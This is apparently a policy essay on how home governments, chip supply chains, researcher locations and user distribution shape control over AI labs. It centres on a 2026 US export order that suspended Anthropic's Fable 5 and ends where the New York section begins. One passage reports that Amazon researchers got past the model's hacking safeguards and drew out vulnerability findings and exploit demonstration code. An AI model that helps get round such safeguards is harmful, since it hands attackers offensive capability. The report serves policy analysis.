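Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as research and travel planning, shows how closely a company can remain tied to a country after leaving it. Its Chinese founders launched it from China in March 2025, then moved the company's headquarters and core staff to Singapore within months. In December 2025, Meta announced it would buy the company. Manus had built its agent mostly on other companies' models, so it was closer to a deployer than to a developer of foundation models. But a Chinese developer that wanted to leave would face much the same obstacles.

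The sale was formally between a Singaporean company and an American one, but China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. The ministry's interest rested on where the founders had developed the technology, which relocating the company could not change. The founders' nationality also gave Beijing leverage, since a government can put pressure on citizens who travel home or have family there.

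A lab's current headquarters are therefore an incomplete guide to which governments can interfere with it. This applies to the G7 and EU countries too. If an American lab moved to Dubai to avoid regulation, the US government could probably still influence it through its chips, its investors and many of its staff.

### Where the computers are

World AI computing capacity reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60 per cent of it, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

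Those shares describe who designed the chips, and it is harder to find out which countries the chips are in. In 2025 Epoch AI published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, in which the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power and China 15 per cent. Other countries had the remaining 10 per cent, so the G7 and EU countries together, including the United States, had between 75 and 85 per cent.

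This is much larger than the group's share of notable models. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose their clusters. The data also date from March 2025. At 3.3-fold growth a year, most of today's capacity has come into use since then, and a few very large new sites could have changed the shares.

A count of buildings is more recent but less useful. Stanford HAI reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The heading above this figure refers to AI data centres, but the text and the map refer only to data centres, and the number is far too high for AI facilities alone. AI data centres worldwide had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts. If every one of them were in the United States, and there were 5,427, the average would be:

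29,600 megawatts / 5,427 ≈ 5.5 megawatts

The big training sites use hundreds of megawatts each, so most of the facilities in the count must be ordinary ones that host websites, company records and the like. The count is therefore weak evidence of where labs can train frontier models.

Mistral intends to build up to 1 gigawatt of AI computing capacity by 2030, which would be about 3 per cent of what the world already had in 2025. That could be enough to support one European developer, but it would hardly change which countries host the world's AI computing.

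### Where the researchers work

On elite research staff, the United States no longer leads. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, looked at authors of papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in the field. It sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors and recorded where they worked:

| Country of work | 2022 | 2025 |
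|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 41% |
| United States | 46% | 34% |
| All others | 27% | 25% |

On these figures, the G7 and EU countries have between 34 and 59 per cent of the researchers. They would need about two thirds of the "all others" row to have a majority. That is possible, but the row also includes Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and India, so the G7 and EU share could easily be above or below half.

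The shift comes partly from China keeping more of its own graduates. Of the researchers who took their first degree in China, 69 per cent now work there, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The United States keeps 89 per cent of its own, and Europe 60 per cent. The United States is still a net importer of researchers, and China is still a net exporter.

A conference sample probably misses many of the people who build the strongest models, most of whom work in California, because frontier labs publish much less than they used to. Peking University now tops Carnegie's list of institutions, where Google was first in 2022, and some of that change may reflect what Google chooses to publish. Stanford HAI, which counts a wider set of authors and inventors, still finds more AI talent in the United States than anywhere else. But it also finds that the number of researchers and developers moving there has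 dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year.

A government has less control over a lab through its researchers than through its computers, because researchers can leave the country. American labs depend heavily on people who grew up and studied in China, so US visa officers can affect a lab's progress without any law on AI, and the Chinese government could do the same by restricting travel.

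### The chip supply chain

No country makes an advanced AI chip by itself. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip with specialised software. A factory, usually owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into a single component.

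Akimitsu measures how concentrated each step is by adding up squared shares, as for countries, but uses companies' market shares in per cent. Competition authorities use this measure, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, to assess mergers. A market with one supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. American authorities treat any market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

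Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Akimitsu gives an index of 4,174 and a share of about 57 per cent for the largest, SK Hynix. Only one split of the remaining 43 per cent, in whole numbers, fits that index:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Competition authorities care about companies, so they stop here. To see which governments have a hold, one has to add up the companies in each country first. If Samsung has the 22 per cent, South Korea has 79 per cent of the market and the United States 21:

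79² + 21² = 6,241 + 441 = 6,682

The memory market is therefore considerably more concentrated by country than by company. The difference is even larger for cloud computing. Its concentration index by company is only 1,410, but the top three providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are all American and together hold 63 per cent of the market, so its index by country is at least 63², or 3,969.

| Step | Leading share | Index | Home of the leading suppliers |
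|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 | Mainly China and the United States |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | United States |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | United States; one has a German parent |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top company) | 4,174 | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Netherlands |

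The top row has the weakest data, because it comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. Still, the overall pattern is clear enough. Customers can choose between a dozen model providers, nearly all of which depend, directly or through their cloud company, on the same few suppliers earlier in the supply chain.

Several of these suppliers are in G7 and EU countries that host no frontier developer. ASML is in the Netherlands. Japan has Tokyo Electron, which dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before printing, and Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, the two largest makers of silicon wafers. Akimitsu puts the top five equipment makers' share of the market at 70 per cent. Those five are ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American companies, so all are based in G7 or EU countries.

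Most of the factories that use this equipment are outside the group. Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge processors and does most of the packaging, and South Korea makes most of the memory. TSMC's new plants in the United States, the first of which have begun operating, will move some production into the group. Like Google DeepMind, these plants have a parent company in another country.

China also has leverage, since it produces 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. In 2024 it banned exports of gallium to the United States. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such cases is losing the supply rather than paying more for it. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a component's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only about 0.1 per cent, but without gallium the manufacturer couldn't make the component.

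A government can have a veto over AI hardware even if its country has no leading models. The first step of the argument counts only developers and deployers, so it leaves out this kind of power. If it also counted suppliers, the Netherlands and Japan would matter much more, and so would Taiwan and South Korea, which the G7-and-EU grouping excludes.

But the veto is hard to use for most of what AI policy tries to do. ASML depends on American technology, including light sources that its subsidiary builds in San Diego, so the Dutch government can't decide entirely on its own. If it refused licences for new machines, TSMC would keep using the ones it already owns. The resulting shortage would build up over years and affect every lab that needs TSMC's chips, including the careful ones. Chip controls can slow a country or a whole industry, but they are poorly suited to making one lab run a safety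 test.

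## Where are the models deployed and used?

Far more countries use AI than develop it. The G7 and EU countries have over half of the world's notable models by most counts, but only about a fifth of its AI users. The United States alone has about 7 per cent of users. Users are not the same as deployers, however, and nobody counts leading deployers directly.

Part of the difficulty is that "deployer" can cover both companies that sell products built on a model, like SAP in the hospital case, and organisations that only use AI in their own work, like the hospital. A student who asks ChatGPT about an essay is not a deployer under the EU AI Act, which exempts personal use. But the best international data are about people like the student, so these data are often used to measure deployment as a whole.

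### Individual users

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in each of 147 economies. The world figure reached 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report on the latest round, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead, and France and Ireland are close to 50 per cent. The United States ranks 21st with 33.0 per cent, behind South Korea with 40.6 per cent. Japan has 24.7 per cent.

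Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They start with diagnostic data from Windows computers, which show how many people visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and then scale up to the whole population:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × adjustment for mobile use

Rates per person make the G7 and EU countries look strong. They took 15 of the top 25 places in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The totals look very different, because most people live elsewhere. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) lists rates by country for the second half of 2025, and multiplying them by rounded working-age populations gives a rough number of users:

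| Place | Working-age people | Share using AI | Users | Share of world's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220 million | 28% | 62 million | 7% |
| The other 30 G7 and EU countries | 430 million | 31% | 132 million | 15% |
| China | 985 million | 16% | 161 million | 19% |
| India | 990 million | 16% | 155 million | 18% |
| Everywhere else | 2,675 million | 13% | 354 million | 41% |
| World | 5,300 million | 16% | 864 million | 100% |

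(Microsoft's list omits five small EU members, which the table assumes match the rest of the EU.)

The 31 countries together have about 22 per cent of users. The United States has more models than the other 30 countries combined, but those 30 have twice as many users.

Microsoft's averages for the Global North and South offer a check on this. If n is the North's share of the world's working-age population, the figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply:

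28.8n + 16.2(1 − n) = 18.8, so n ≈ 21%

North's share of users ≈ 0.21 × 28.8 / 18.8 ≈ 32%

If the Global North includes all 31 countries, they have at most 32 per cent of the world's users, because the North also includes other places, such as Australia. The equivalent figure for the first half of 2025 is 31 per cent. Use grew by about a quarter in both North and South over that year, so where the world's users live has hardly changed, although the gap between the two rates of use, which Microsoft stresses, widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

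The biggest weakness in these estimates is the data on China, which Misra and colleagues warn are limited, as are their data on Russia and Iran. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than three times the figure in the table. Its survey may include occasional users whom Microsoft's method misses. With that number, the G7 and EU share would fall to 16 per cent. If China had no AI users, the share would still be only 28 per cent.

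Europe is probably undercounted too. In parts of Europe most people refuse to send Microsoft diagnostic data, and for countries with a low opt-in rate Misra and colleagues mix the local figure with the world average:

adjusted rate = r × local rate + (1 − r) × world average

Here r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If 60 per cent of a country's Microsoft users use AI, the world average is 30 per cent, and r is one half, the adjusted rate is 45 per cent, which is a quarter too low. This error matters for country rankings but not for the main result, because even if Microsoft had missed half of all users in the 30 non-American members, the group would have only a third of the world's users.

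Two other gaps limit how well the figures measure deployment. Some countries get a regional average instead of their own estimate, which is why Nigeria, with over 200 million people, has the same rate as Togo. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) also notes that the measure covers only selected AI websites and apps. It leaves out AI features inside other software, so a doctor at the hospital in Lyon who read AI summaries all day in SAP's product would not count as a user.

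### Heavy and paying users

Counting users gives the same weight to someone who tries a chatbot once and someone who works with it all day. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, instead measures the amount of use, and the United States fares much better by that measure. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) gives the United States 21.6 per cent of Claude use in 2025, ahead of India with 7.2 per cent and Brazil, Japan and South Korea with 3.7 per cent each. Anthropic reports that India was still second, with 5.8 per cent, in a sample of about a million conversations from November 2025.

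These figures imply that the G7 and EU countries accounted for between 25 and 85 per cent of Claude use. The United States and Japan together had 25 per cent, while India, Brazil and South Korea, which are outside the group, together had 15 per cent. The figures don't show which countries had the other 60 per cent.

Anthropic also divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. In March 2026, India scored 0.28 and ranked 98th of 116 countries, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026).

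The index also shows which countries are missing from it. Working backwards from India's figures gives its share of the population that Anthropic used:

7.2% / 0.27 ≈ 27%

But India has only about 19 per cent of the world's working-age people. The difference is probably because Anthropic compares India only with countries where it offers Claude, which do not include China. So even a complete table of Claude use would overstate the G7 and EU share of AI use worldwide.

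Paying customers are distributed differently from users overall. According to Microsoft, South Korea has the most ChatGPT subscribers after the United States, but by Microsoft's usage rates, India has about 14 times as many AI users as South Korea. If "leading" refers to revenue, rich countries will therefore rank much higher than they do by number of users.

### Organisations that use AI at work

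Official business surveys come closer to counting deployers. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks businesses with at least 10 employees whether they use AI. The share using it rose from 8.1 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of the results by the Italian telecoms company TIM. The share varies widely within the EU. It was 42 per cent in Denmark, 37.8 in Finland and 35 in Sweden, but 8.4 in Poland and 5.2 in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

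Not all of this use involves foundation models, because Eurostat also asks about older kinds of AI. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language (11.8 per cent of businesses), followed by creating images, video or audio (9.5 per cent), according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Only 8.8 per cent of businesses used AI to generate text or speech, which is less than half of those that used any AI.

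Comparing these results with other countries' is risky. The US Census Bureau's survey put AI use among American businesses at 9.7 per cent in August 2025, about half the EU figure. But that survey includes businesses with fewer than 10 employees, and at the time its question covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks.

Private surveys can differ even more. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI in 2024, while Eurostat's figure for the EU that year was 13.5 per cent. McKinsey's respondents are probably larger companies that are more interested in AI, whereas Eurostat's sample includes many small builders and hotels.

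A yes-or-no survey is also a poor way to find leading deployers, since it counts Siemens and a bakery with 12 employees as one user each. Data on spending would be better. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracks American businesses' spending on AI using records from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, and finds that AI spending reached a new peak in October 2026, up 1.65 per cent on September. But the records cover only Ramp's customers in one country.

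These surveys can't be used to calculate the G7 and EU share because none of them covers Chinese or Indian businesses on the same terms. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects official figures from its members, which do not include China or India.

### Companies that build products on models

The best source on companies that sell AI products is *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, a study by the Berlin think tank interface. It covers 24,468 active start-ups that work on or with AI, launched since 2012, and are headquartered in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. A few develop foundation models, but most are much closer to deployers.

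The United States leads in most markets, but by much less than it leads in models. It has 51 per cent of the start-ups that make general business software, and the EU has 33 per cent. In finance and insurance, the United States has 47 per cent of start-ups, the EU 30 per cent and the United Kingdom 19 per cent. The EU leads in manufacturing and supply chains, where Germany is particularly strong. By comparison, the EU has about 2 per cent of these places' notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025.

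The start-ups are also more scattered within the EU. Paris, Berlin, Amsterdam, Munich and Stockholm together have a quarter of them, while the San Francisco Bay Area produced more than 40% of the world's notable models in the planning institute's count.

interface says that its data probably miss more start-ups in the United States than elsewhere, so the true American lead may be larger. The data also favour companies with venture capital and those that sell to businesses. The biggest limitation for testing the claim is that they cover no country in Asia, so they can't give a world share. And they leave out older companies altogether. SAP, founded in 1972, is not in the sample, although it surely deploys AI to more people than most of the start-ups do.

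### Whose models people use

Where a model's users live does not show which government has authority over its developer. Microsoft found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that offers a free chatbot and downloadable models, was most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa, where Huawei helped promote DeepSeek, used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Few people used it in North America or Europe. American services are restricted or hard to pay for in many of the places where DeepSeek was popular, so price and access probably mattered at least as much as quality.

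Chinese models are much more prominent on the routing platform OpenRouter, where the open-weight ones alone had about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026. The index of about 1,150 that Akimitsu gives for the use of models is equivalent to between eight and nine companies of equal size. Grouping the companies by country, as with memory chips, shows much more concentration. China's 66 per cent alone gives an index of at least:

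66² = 4,356

This is equivalent to at most 2.3 countries, about the same as for notable models. OpenRouter customers can choose from many companies, but most of what they choose comes from companies under one government.

The two-thirds share that Chinese models have on OpenRouter can't be applied to AI use worldwide. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, large companies that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, and most people in China, who can use Chinese services without an intermediary. OpenRouter's customers are mainly programmers willing to switch models, and many want the cheapest one that can do the job.

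OpenRouter's figures also give more weight to heavy users, because it counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A programmer whose coding agent uses 100 million tokens a month would count as much as about 667 ordinary users who each ask ten questions a day at 500 tokens per question (150,000 tokens a month). Cheap models are especially attractive for such heavy use, which raises their share of tokens further above their share of users or revenue.

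The figures show that many programmers find Chinese models good enough to build on, but not where those programmers are. If a start-up in Texas builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model, the developer is Chinese but the deployer is American.

### Can anyone show where the leading deployers are?

There is no agreed list of leading deployers, and the answer depends heavily on how one would draw it up.

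One way to identify the leading deployers is to rank companies by how many people use their AI products. The top of that list would include OpenAI, Google, Meta and ByteDance, which all develop the models behind their products. Most leading deployers might well be in G7 and EU countries by this measure, but only because they are also the leading developers. The claim about where deployers are located would then add almost nothing to the claim about developers.

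Ranking organisations by how much they spend on other companies' models would avoid this problem. American companies would probably rank high, given their size and how much of Claude's use is in the United States. Checking this would require customer records from all the main developers, including the Chinese ones, and some estimate for companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Developers keep those records private.

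A third ranking could order deployers by how much depends on their decisions. It would include hospitals, banks, armies and tax offices, which every large country has. The G7 and EU seem unlikely to have a majority of the leading deployers by this definition, though nobody has tried to count.

The closest thing to an existing list of deployers is Lippoldt's set of leading AI firms, 82 per cent of which are in G7 and EU countries. It includes some companies better known for using AI than for developing foundation models, such as Duolingo. This is the best available evidence for the claim about deployers, but it isn't strong, because hospitals and government departments could not have qualified for the list.

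The claim that most leading deployers are in the G7 and EU countries is therefore unproven, and it would be false if "deployers" were stretched to mean users. Deployment is much less concentrated than development. Based on Microsoft's rates of AI use, users are spread as widely as if they were divided equally among about 13 countries. The equivalent figure for notable models is about 2.3 countries. India doesn't appear in Stanford HAI's country chart of notable models for 2025, yet it has about two and a half times as many AI users as the United States.

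## What can a lab's home government do that others cannot?

If it has a suitable law, the US government can search OpenAI's offices, question Anthropic's engineers under oath or forbid either company to serve customers in Brazil. The Indian government can't do any of these things, even though India has more AI users than the United States. Such powers come from controlling the territory where a lab's people, records, money or computers are, and some of them apply long before there is a product for other governments to regulate.

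### Powers that come with territory

Any government can demand information from a company that wants to sell in its market. A home government can also enforce the demand against people and documents. If a lab in San Francisco ignores a subpoena, an American court can fine it, jail the responsible executive for contempt and have officers seize the files. A home government can also require disclosure before training starts, as the American executive order of October 2023 did when it used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs they were still planning.

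A home government needs a law to compel a lab, however. Google DeepMind has its head office a few miles from Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Even so, the institute relies on the labs' goodwill for access to their models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Approval before release would work like the licensing of a new medicine. The developer would apply, officials would test the model, and releasing it without permission would be an offence. A foreign regulator can set up the same procedure, but it can block release only in its own market. A home government can forbid release everywhere, and could also require permission for the training run.

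Export controls limit what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. They usually apply once a model exists, whether or not it has been released. Controls on chips apply before training, but they restrict labs in other countries. Foreign governments have no equivalent power over the lab, since no British or French law can stop an American company from serving Japan.

Liability applies after someone is harmed, although the prospect of paying damages can change a lab's decisions earlier. Courts anywhere can hear claims about harm to local people, but most of a lab's assets, records and witnesses are at home, so a plaintiff who wins abroad may collect nothing. In August 2025 the parents of a Californian teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Within weeks the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT, though it's hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed.

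A government can also give orders to a lab's staff at any stage, such as forbidding them to share technical information with foreigners or requiring them to preserve documents. It can protect employees who report dangers, and officials may learn more from these reports than from an inspection.

Power and building permits apply earliest. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. A refusal could have slowed training there. But these permits are controlled by whoever governs the site, which may be a county or a country other than the lab's home. They are also badly suited to AI safety, because they deal with air quality, noise and the electricity grid rather than how a model behaves.

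| Power | When it can apply | What other governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | From before training | Make disclosure a condition of selling in their market |
| Approval | Before training or release | Keep the model out of their own market |
| Export control on models | Before or after release | Nothing equivalent |
| Liability | After harm | Hear local claims, but often struggle to collect |
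| Orders to staff | At any stage | Pressure staff who live there or are their citizens |
| Power and building permits | Before training | Use them only if the data centre is on their territory |

### The order to Anthropic

The main test of these powers came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

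Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, even though an export control in principle restricts only foreigners.

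Deployers lost access along with individual users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales platforms and coding tools might be sending requests to the withdrawn models automatically. Anthropic's weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had an alternative.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the bypass was too narrow to justify recalling a product.

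### Was the order legal?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. It had never used one to control a frontier model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the export regulations allow a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

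The second ground fits the order poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order applied to every foreigner. Anthropic needed a licence to serve any of them, whether a dentist in Toronto or a Russian intelligence officer.

It is also doubtful whether the model counts as "technology" under the export rules. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name such an item.

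The most disputed point is whether letting someone use a model is an export. The US Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it doesn't already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might respond. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This requires a "release" of the technology, and a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign lab can train a rough copy of a model by asking it enough questions (a technique called distillation). But the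 deemed-export rule expressly exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

The legal case for the order therefore looks weak, but this made little difference in June, because a home government can stop a model much faster than a court can decide whether it was allowed to. Anthropic complied with the order the same evening. An affected customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after they had been in force for 18 days.

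### What other governments could do

In the short run, other governments could do very little. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the shutdown a "wake-up call", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. None of their governments could order Anthropic to restore the models, because complying would have broken American law. Hosting the models on European computers wouldn't have helped either, because the order also required a licence for "reexport" (from one foreign country to another) and "in-country transfer" (a change of hands within a foreign country).

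Allied governments could ask Washington for exemptions, which the G7 discussed in its talks on "trusted partners". They could also use other models, or try to depend less on American ones. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points to the European Commission's plan to strengthen the EU's own chips, cloud computing and AI, and to an AI strategy in which Canada promised more "sovereignty". Both governments announced these plans before the order or around the same time, and the plans will take years to carry out. Europe's main developer, Mistral, still trains on American chips.

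The outcome would have been different if Anthropic had published the models' weights, because the company could not then have switched the models off. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A home government therefore has much more power over released models when the developer keeps them on its own servers.

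### What the order changed

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

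The new classifier applied to users everywhere, so in this case a home government's action against one lab changed what people used worldwide. This fits the argument for focusing on home governments.

It is less clear whether the order made the world safer. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable, and the order greatly changed the developer's behaviour while doing little to reduce the risk.

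### A licensing system in practice?

OpenAI changed its plans without receiving any order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had planned an open launch but the government had requested a limited release. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

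In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing system. He argues that the steps together amount to one because the government sets a standard, sees models early, influences who gets them first and has shown what it can do to a company that displeases it.

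Conner returned to the subject in October on the legal site Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

That last question had already caused a dispute with Britain. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

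The White House relented in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) includes Google DeepMind among the labs whose unreleased models the institute could test again. If that is correct, an American request had kept British officials from testing the unreleased models of a lab based in London.

"Licensing" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but the system is much weaker than a real licence. Conner's evidence consists of one order, which the government soon withdrew, and one delay of 12 days. A developer with good lawyers might refuse the next request. A Just Security article on the administration's AI policy argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme that had no basis in statute. The June order suggests that even a quick ruling might come too late for a company losing customers every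 day, which is probably why a request can be enough to make a developer comply.

### Federal policy at the end of 2026

On paper, American federal policy towards frontier developers is almost entirely voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains how the order works. Security agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

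The briefing also notes that major developers can decline to take part. Because the tests measure hacking ability, they might not cover a model that is dangerous mainly for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, goes further into how labs run themselves. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the Accord sets no fine for missing them.

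Congress could make some of this binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, arrange for it to evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in which other powers they would add:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
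- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would use the most powers, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, so several generations of models could come out before those measures applied.

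### California

Individual states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a binding law written for frontier developers. The San Francisco Bay Area produces more notable models than all of China, so a California rule on local labs covers more notable models than any foreign government's rule on its own labs could.

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

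- publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury
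- send the emergency office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
- protect employees who report serious dangers

The duty on internal models matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models stronger than any they have released, and rules that apply when a company sells something do little to regulate models that are not for sale.

The law is modest in other ways. It requires no approval and doesn't say how safe a model must be. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, that is:

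$1 million / $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue

Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that quotes the company's own framework, may worry a developer more than the fine.

The threshold is a problem too, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. A lab that has trained one model above the threshold must have a framework, but it does not have to publish SB 53's report for a later model below the threshold, even if that model is better. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

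### New York

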